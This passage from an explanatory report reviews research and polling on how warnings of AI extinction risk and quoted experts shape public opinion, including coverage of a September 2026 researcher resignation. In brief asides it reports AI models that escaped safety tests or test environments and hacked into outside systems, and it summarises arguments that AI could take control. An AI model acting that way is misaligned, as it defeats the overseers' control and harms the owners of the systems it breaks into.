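This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about biased software or misinformation. But participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas editors have limited space and ministers have limited time. If a newspaper runs a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software, its readers don't develop whatever concern the second story would have raised. Comparing people who read extinction headlines with people who read nothing cannot detect that effect.

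*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not against distraction in funding or regulation. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

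Counts of news coverage are more relevant to the claim about newspapers. Until mid-2026, they showed extinction taking up a small share of articles about AI. Nobody has run an experiment on whether extinction takes up too much of politicians' time.

### Hopeful and frightening descriptions of AI

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested single-sentence messages about AI in a survey of 1,936 Americans in March 2020. One group read that "some say" AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (a "social progress" frame). A second group read that some say it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (a "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

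Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. On a combined scale from 0 to 4, where higher means more support for AI, the averages were:

| Sentence read | Support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, and it was less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Pictures strengthened the effect when they matched the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the frightening sentence with images of murderous machines from the Terminator and Avengers films. In an earlier experiment with students, Obozintsev found that an article combining the two frames made them feel more positive about AI but had no other clear effect on their opinions.

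Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In May 2024 another team gave 829 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits and gave 877 a parallel article on its risks. Another 1,330 people read only a definition of AI. On scales from 1 to 7, the article about risks worsened people's expectations of AI's effect on areas such as jobs, health care and education by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits improved them by 0.40.

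Both articles discussed the areas the questions covered, which probably made these effects larger. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They had no such test for the control group, so the three groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21 points after the article about risks and did not fall after the one about benefits. People can evidently become much more pessimistic about AI without becoming much more supportive of regulation, perhaps because most already wanted some. The risk article dealt mainly with everyday harms such as surveillance and worse schooling, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to warnings of extinction.

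In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford that tested warnings about existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read versions of an article explaining how powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth read no article. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasised efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

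The frightening version raised perceived risk the most. Of the people who read it, 9% called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of people who read nothing. It also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other versions did. All three versions raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

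Readers also found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work. The experiment suggests that what people want done depends on whether they think it would help, as well as on how afraid they are. But Johanna tested only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

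### Arguments with and without counterarguments

News reports usually pair a warning with a reply. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the closest test of this for AI risk, an informal set of four polls with about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similar, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

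The arguments came from a list that the organisation also published as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue their own goals, that nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be capable enough to take control of the future. One listed counterargument is that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

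| | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument followed by counterarguments (40 people) | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Argument alone (about 500 people) | 20% | 15% | 65% |

If people who changed their minds had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 attempts. The average rise of about 1.3 percentage points among people who read an argument alone is less certain. The difference between the 20% and the 15% is not quite statistically significant.

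AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the difference between the two rows. That is plausible, but the 40 people took part in an earlier poll. Participants were not randomly assigned to read counterarguments, so other differences between the polls may have contributed. The answers were also very sensitive to format. People who chose from ranges gave much lower estimates than people who typed a number.

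This is weak evidence that balanced news reports reassure people about AI. The counterarguments came last and nobody answered them, whereas a reporter can put the sceptic first or let the worried researcher reply. In Koehler's experiment with economists, changing the order of two comments affected how far readers thought the experts agreed. The participants in these polls also read arguments without names, titles or employers. They reported their own beliefs, so a lower estimate could mean that they found the counterarguments convincing or that they now thought experts disagreed.

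One of the arguments concerned expert opinion, and it did worst at raising estimates in the main poll. A reader who commented on the results suggested that this was because the argument, which told people that experts take extinction seriously, gave 5% as an example, while participants' own estimates already averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and gives the experts' 5% as much weight as their own view should come down to 14.5%. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking may be partly luck. Still, an accurate report of expert concern can reassure people who were more worried than the experts.

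### Tests without a control group

At a Harvard University event in March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk and then answered counterarguments. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimated probability of an extinction-level outcome rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it.

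Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised theirs, but none of the ten self-described experts did, and two of those experts lowered theirs. The expert group is very small, though Field's survey of AI researchers also found that reading a short passage barely changed their opinions.

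The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour in a room with people worried about extinction. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. About half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and they may have been less impressed than those who did. Participants also chose from ranges of probability, so moving up one step in the middle of the scale counted as 20 percentage points. Kestin and Soares were writing about their own event, which is another reason for outsiders to repeat the study.

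The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, used the same before-and-after method on real news items. Its *Paper Summary* reports that 500 American and Dutch participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at 13.5% on average before reading an article or watching a video, and at 20.3% afterwards. Some of this rise may come from asking participants twice, which seemed to increase worry in the 2019 climate experiment.

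Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, compared seven items. It suggests that warnings work better in outlets people trust, because items from the Economist and CNN generally had more effect than items from Fox News. But trust in the outlet cannot explain the gap between two articles in TIME. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate of risk by 11 points, among the largest rises, while one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4, among the smallest. Only 50 people saw each item and the texts differed in many ways, so the study cannot show whether the author, the argument or chance was responsible.

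### Which messages make people want to act?

Campaigners want to know which warnings lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last.

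Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. Johanna's results do not fit this explanation well, because people who read the frightening article were more likely than the control group to say they would read more about AI risk and discuss it with others.

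This kind of test, known as maximum difference scaling, measures only how strong the messages are relative to one another. Some theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive, and without a control group the test can't show whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act than no message at all. What people say they find compelling is also a doubtful guide to what changes their minds. In the main AI Impacts poll, participants rated a dummy argument that AI might contribute to making music among the most compelling.

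The result doesn't cover all catastrophic risk either. Weapons of mass destruction were a separate theme, which did better than existential risk even though an AI-assisted attack could kill millions. The researchers call extinction the weakest theme in every demographic group, but they also report that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test took place in October 2025, and later events may have changed how people respond. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as grounds for concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

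For the August groups, the company replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants were horrified. But it gives no figures, and the August participants were different people who heard a script with several other changes, including an open admission that the danger sounds like science fiction.

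The comparison suggests that evidence of what AI has done may persuade some audiences more than the word of someone who builds it. The July groups also supported specific rules, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for some policies meant to prevent extinction without convincing people of the risk.

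### The missing experiment

None of these studies, and apparently no other published experiment, varied which experts a news report quoted on catastrophic AI risk and then measured what readers believed about expert opinion. *The hype effect* describes a related experiment in which 622 Americans watched AI news videos that differed in source and degree of exaggeration, but the videos covered self-driving cars and finance, and the researchers measured the credibility of scientists and journalists.

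The missing experiment could use a single article about catastrophic AI risk in six versions:

| Experts quoted | Survey result included? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Two who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more | No |
| One who says 10% or more and one who says less | No |
| Two who say less than 10% | No |
| Two who say 10% or more | Yes |
| One who says 10% or more and one who says less | Yes |

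The survey result would be a weight-of-evidence statement giving the shares of AI researchers who put the risk above and below 10%. Comparing versions with and without it would show whether one sentence can correct the impression left by two alarmed experts, and whether it helps when the quotations are already balanced.

The quotations should be real, about equally long and contain similar amounts of argument. Otherwise readers might change their estimates because one expert argued better. Researchers should also rotate several pairs of experts through each version, so that the results don't depend on one person's eloquence. In addition, they could describe the same expert as a Nobel laureate to a random half of the readers and as a computer scientist to the rest.

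The main question would be: "Out of 100 researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, how many do you think see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something as bad?" The AI Impacts survey puts the true figure between 38 and 51, depending on how its question was worded, so the researchers could measure how far each version moved readers towards or away from it. They should also ask how many of the 100 would name extinction as their greatest worry. The London survey suggests about three. An article could easily make readers more accurate on one of these questions and less accurate on the other.

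Participants would then estimate the risk themselves and say how much they worry about present harms. They should also choose between specific policies with stated drawbacks, such as safety tests that delay new medical tools. Asking them again a month later would show whether they still remember the experts' views after forgetting the article.

The number of participants needed depends on which outcome researchers measure. In the climate experiments, a balanced article lowered perceived consensus by about a quarter of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers need about 250 people per version, or 1,500 in total. The 97% message changed support for action by only 0.09 standard deviations in the large American test. To detect an effect that small, they would need about 1,900 people per version, or more than 11,000 in total. Hoes and Gilardi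 recruited nearly that many across their three experiments.

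## Coverage and opinion polls around the September 2026 extinction warnings

In September 2026, one researcher's resignation post drew more attention to the risk of extinction from AI than any earlier warning from inside the industry. Exposure to the post was not randomized, and most of the polls that followed used questions with no earlier results for comparison. The episode therefore provides clearer evidence of how journalists presented expert opinion than of how their reports changed public opinion.

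### A resignation and its supporters

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

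Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is too weak for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

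Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. A reader who merged the two posts would infer a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither of them gave.

On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton supported Hubinger in a BBC interview, calling 10% "a not unreasonable estimate" of the risk. Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, also issued a statement as he rejoined the company. Axios reported that he had joined its board and safety committee, while Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he had joined its nonprofit safety team. The difference matters a little because a board member's warning is closer to a statement by the company.

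Christiano's warning about deaths was conditional. Axios quotes him as saying that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people could die if that happens. Semafor reported that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, but quoted "Most people could die" without the condition. Its headline presented him as reaffirming a warning of extinction, which is different from both permanent loss of control and mass death.

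Anthropic and OpenAI said very little officially in the first days. On the afternoon of 9 September, the Associated Press reported that neither company had immediately responded to requests for comment (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). The Next Web noted that Anthropic had issued no corporate response and that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate rather than a company forecast.

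Around 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call.

### Six news reports

Six reports on the first days of the episode, two of them from Axios, give an idea of how reporters weighed individuals, companies and sceptics. They are too few to represent the press, and none is from television, where Coxon gave interviews. The second Axios report is *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

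| Report | Who expresses alarm | Company response | Doubts about the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani, Associated Press | Coxon | Neither company had replied | None |
| The Next Web | Coxon, Hubinger | Anthropic had issued none | Unnamed researchers put the risk far lower |
| Semafor | Hinton, Christiano | Not mentioned | None |
| Axios, on the extinction debate | Coxon, Hubinger, Hinton, Christiano, Musk, Amodei | Not mentioned | Some people saw Hubinger's post as a gaffe or as marketing |
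| Axios, on Coxon's shares | Coxon | Not mentioned | None |
| Lichtenberg, Fortune | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Hinton | Not mentioned | A post's reach is not evidence that it is true |

The table lists eight people from AI companies or research who express alarm. None of the six reports names an expert who considers extinction unlikely, and none gives a figure from a survey of AI researchers.

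The Axios report on the extinction debate gives four people's estimates. Hubinger's is above 10%, Hinton's is 10–20%, Musk's is as high as 20%, and Amodei's is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A reader with no prior view who treated these four as a random sample of AI researchers would estimate that 83% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more ((4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2)). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the share was between 38% and 51%.

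Hubinger's view is further from the middle of the field than his percentage alone would indicate, because it covers a shorter period. He gave a chance of more than 10% for the next ten years, while 41% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 10% or more for the next hundred. However, researchers may have become more worried since 2023, and people at the leading companies may always have been more worried than the rest.

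The reporters can reasonably say that they were covering a resignation and had to quote the person who resigned. What Coxon and Hubinger revealed about their colleagues was also news. But several of the reports brought in Hinton or Musk, neither of whom had just resigned, and that space could have gone to a sceptic or a survey result.

Journalists also described Coxon's standing very differently. Axios called him a "whistleblower" in a headline, although he says in the same article that he has not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Philip Ball called him a "junior researcher", while Marcus considers it absurd to describe someone with more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI as entry-level. Axios also reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares, and that he still holds shares in OpenAI,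 which helps readers judge his motives.

Some reports also inflated the audience. Axios wrote that the post had drawn over 110 million views on X. Huamani wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg referred to over 100 million accounts. One person who scrolls past a post several times can add several views, so the number of people who saw it was probably much smaller than the number of views.

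Even so, earlier warnings drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post reached a public already angry about data centres. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing.

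Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. It can also raise perceived consensus without any change in what experts think.

### The argument over the coverage

Doubts about the warnings appeared mainly in opinion pieces. Marcus complains that journalists too rarely separate what Coxon can know, such as what his colleagues fear, from what he is guessing. Showing that the fear is justified would require explaining how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human, and Marcus has never seen anyone in Coxon's camp do this with any sophistication. A reporter could address this criticism by adding one sentence.

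In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October), Ball finds "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from. In Ball's view, most coverage rested on the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

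The six reports fit Ball's description fairly well. But Ball also calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. That claim is harder to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were published researchers, many of them outside the leading companies.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept), Lennard (2026) argues that even if the warnings are sincere, talk of extinction gives executives a convenient way to avoid the harms AI is already causing. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

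The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget present harms. They cannot test Lennard's main claim, which is about what executives can avoid discussing. A poll could measure whether people blame companies less for present harms after hearing extinction warnings, but it would still leave out politicians.

In the Irish Times, O'Connell (2026) argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's desire for investment. But Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings. If fear attracted investors straight away, prices should have risen. Share prices move for many reasons, however, and investors could still become keener in the long run.

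In the same newspaper's media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complains instead that coverage of the debate leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Someone who read all six reports would know what several alarmed people think but not how common their view is among researchers.

Other journalists treated the warnings as information that the public had been missing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the danger as "a clear reality, not hype" to people inside the companies, who work with models nobody outside has seen. Almost anything they say about it sounds suspicious, because a company that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars looks either hypocritical or manipulative. Insiders' access to unreleased models is a good reason to listen to them about how fast AI is improving, but a weaker reason to trust their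 estimates of the odds of extinction.

The Next Web considered Hubinger's number newsworthy whether or not it was correct, because someone paid to work on the problem was willing to state it publicly. Axios said that influential figures in AI had been saying similar things for years. If so, the coverage came late, and the millions of people who first learned of the debate in September could have read about it long before.

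Hashim complained that journalists ignored what insiders thought, while others complain that journalists exaggerate alarm. Both complaints could therefore be right, about different periods. The newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied in 2021 and 2022 barely mentioned a threat to humanity, while the six reports from this one week quoted almost only alarmed people.

### Similar questions with very different answers

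The London polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, starting five days after Coxon's post. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. News reports rounded the 63% total to "about two-thirds".

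Landymore's headline presented this as a majority of Americans being "terrified". The figure is a majority only if it includes people who chose "moderate", and few terrified people would describe the risk that way. The two stronger answers totaled 37%, while 22% saw very little risk or none.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. AI researchers in the London survey also named malicious use and misuse more often than anything else.

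Several earlier polls had asked Americans about the same danger in different words. According to MarketingProfs, YouGov asked 1,110 adults in late 2024 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Android Central reported a poll from late 2025 on how likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity". The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey that asked 3,008 registered voters whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

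| Source | Date | What people answered about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarketingProfs | 27 November–3 December 2024 | Concerned that it will end the human race | 36% |
| Android Central | Late 2025 | Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity | 63% |
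| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Someone who has thought all along that there is a 10% chance of extinction would have said in June that extinction was not likely. In September, the same person might well have called the risk moderate and expressed some concern. A newspaper that used the last three rows to report that fear of extinction had nearly tripled since June would be counting this person as newly afraid, even though their view had not changed.

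The gap between 53% and 27% must also partly come from differences in the questions, since nothing suggests that fear halved in the first half of 2026. "Destroy humanity" may suggest a ruined society as well as everyone's death. The Argument also polled only registered voters.

Naming AI in a poll question makes less difference than one might expect. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% of Americans were concerned. The figure was 43% among people who had worked in the technology industry, so familiarity with the industry did not seem to affect concern much.

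Poll results on what to do about AI are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

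Many people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one. A June survey of voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found the same effect on another subject. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the question offered safety standards as an alternative (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). The clearest agreement is on pace. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans held that view, but people can hold it because they worry about jobs or schools, without thinking about extinction.

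### Questions asked more than once

A poll can measure change only if it repeats a question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports results from a repeated question about extinction. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for years whether people feel more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life. Quinnipiac repeated a question about harm in daily life, and Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the earlier results for that question.

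| Question | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 52% in summer 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |

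The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance. Even with only 250 liberals in each survey, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 9 points. But the rise happened at some point over three years, so it cannot be attributed to September's coverage.

Party politics is a likely reason that conservatives did not also become more worried. Alarming news alone should have worried them too, unless they saw much less of it or believed it less. The Express Tribune notes that President Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings of extinction. In 2025, Walter and colleagues had found that liberals and conservatives had similar opinions of AI scientists.

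The size of the party gap depends on how strong an answer the pollster counts. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll for the Economist on 18–21 September. Majorities in both parties may see some danger, but far fewer Republicans than Democrats consider it very serious.

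Only the Quinnipiac question was asked both shortly before and shortly after the warnings. The result fell from 55% to 53%, a change small enough to be chance. This is some evidence that the episode did not make people more negative about AI in general, but it shows little about their views on extinction risk, because a person can learn that AI researchers fear a catastrophe and still expect a chatbot to be useful at work.

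Polls differ on whether concern about AI was already rising before September. Quinnipiac's measure of perceived harm in daily life rose 11 points in the year to March. Gallup found that attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Pew found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. But concern on Pew's general question barely changed between 2023 and June 2026. Its large increase came earlier, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, in the first months after ChatGPT's release.

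Even with better polls, other news would make it hard to isolate the effect of the warnings. Huamani recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that summer that their models had escaped from safety tests and got into real computer systems. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics appeared on 8 September, according to Live Science, the day Coxon resigned. By the time Public First began polling for Politico, the heads of three AI companies had also called for a slowdown.

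Asking people whether they had seen Coxon's post would not solve the problem. People who follow AI closely were more likely to see it, and many were probably already more worried. In YouGov's survey from late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

### Fearing extinction and voting on something else

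The Argument's June survey also asked voters to name their two most important issues. Only 6% included AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two, which is enough to work out the rest of the table:

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
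| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity made it a top issue (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of the others (4 ÷ 73). The published figures are rounded, so the first share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Either way, the belief made surprisingly little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a political priority.

The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Someone who cares about AI may care more about prices and health care, and the question allowed only two answers. AI researchers showed a similar pattern when the London team asked them for their greatest worry. But most of the worried researchers gave extinction a fairly small probability, so they had good reason to name something more likely. These voters said extinction was likely and still ranked other issues higher.

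Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He expects opinion to change quickly if that happens, as it did when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Overturning Roe had polled badly in the abstract, and it became a serious problem for Republicans once it happened.

Voters may also think that no politician can prevent extinction, or that it is far off, since the question as reported set no deadline. Some may have answered "likely" quickly, without having considered the question before or formed a belief strong enough to affect their vote. AI is also only one of the threats to humanity that voters may worry about. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans asked in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction chose nuclear war most often (55%).

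Trippenbach and colleagues, writing before the September warnings, saw little strong evidence that earlier high-profile warnings of extinction had increased public interest in regulating AI. The later polls do not show whether Coxon's warning did. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But support for rules was already high in June, when voters in the AIPI survey preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

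Survey respondents can agree with a proposal without giving anything up, so high support may be weak evidence of their priorities. Repeating The Argument's question about top issues would be a better test. A rise well above 6% in the share naming AI after September would mean that the warnings, or other events that summer, had changed what voters want politicians to work on. If the share stayed near 6%, the most widely seen warning so far would have made little difference to how voters rank AI.

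### What people think the experts believe

None of the poll results above measures what people think experts believe. The closest result comes from another question in the Politico poll, where about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing.

People can think a speaker is sincere but wrong, so the result does not establish Landymore's conclusion that the public is, by and large, "buying what AI leaders are saying". Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If about 50% consider the warnings sincere and 74% distrust the leaders, at least 24% must do both, assuming that opinion did not change much between the two polls. These people may believe that executives are honestly reporting fear inside the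 industry but not trust them to handle the danger.

The sincerity of a few executives is also not evidence of how many researchers agree with them. Two people could both believe that Amodei means what he says but disagree about whether nearly all AI researchers share his fears or hardly any do. A week of reports without a named sceptic could have pushed many people towards thinking that nearly all do, but nobody appears to have measured public beliefs about this before or after that week.

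Greater public fear of AI after September would have at least two plausible explanations. People may have learned that some insiders are frightened and concluded that most experts are, or stories of AI agents breaking into real computers may have frightened them directly. Pollsters could distinguish between these explanations by adding a question to a survey they already repeat, asking people what they think AI researchers believe.

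## Expert disagreement in the record of AI policy decisions

Speeches, committee papers and veto messages show which experts politicians cited and what they cited them for, but rarely whether the experts changed anyone's vote. A minister may quote a scientist to justify a plan that officials wrote months earlier, and a phone call that did change the minister's mind may go unrecorded. Dates help a little by ruling out the influence of warnings that came after a decision.

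### Doubt as a strategy

Internal company papers can show more, since their writers did not expect the public to read them. In 1964, the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described doubt as "our product" and as the best way to compete with the facts people had heard about smoking. The company did not have to disprove the Surgeon General's conclusion as long as smokers thought experts still disagreed about it.

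In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, drafted a similar plan for climate science. Its signs of victory included media coverage that reflected "balance" and ordinary citizens who recognised uncertainties in the science. Boykoff and Boykoff found this kind of balance in about half of the newspaper stories on the causes of warming between 1988 and 2002. The plan cannot explain the stories written before 1998, when reporters were presumably following their own rules about fairness, but the industry clearly understood that those rules could help it.

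The effect on policy is harder to trace than the intention. One of the few documents that link the two is a 2001 briefing note prepared for a State Department official before a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group. According to the note, President Bush had rejected the Kyoto climate treaty partly because of the group's input. The note is imperfect evidence, because officials tend to flatter the groups they meet. Bush also had other reasons to reject the treaty, since the Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining any such treaty that set no limits for developing countries.

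AI differs from both cases because AI companies have publicised the danger themselves. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could encourage doubt about catastrophe or, as Kayser-Bril argues, talk about catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms. No published internal document appears to show an AI company planning either.

Public statements can at least reveal inconsistency. In 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a safety bill, KQED reported that prominent industry figures, including many who had raised safety concerns, were dismissing those concerns as science fiction. Someone who fears a catastrophe can reasonably think a particular bill is bad, but it is harder to see how the same person could call the fear itself fiction.

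Tobacco companies had to manufacture much of the disagreement about smoking, whereas surveys find that AI researchers really do disagree about the probability of catastrophe. An AI company can therefore quote sincere experts whether it wants to encourage doubt or alarm. The fact that a company benefits from an expert's opinion doesn't show that the opinion is wrong or that the company paid for it.

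### The 2023 extinction statement

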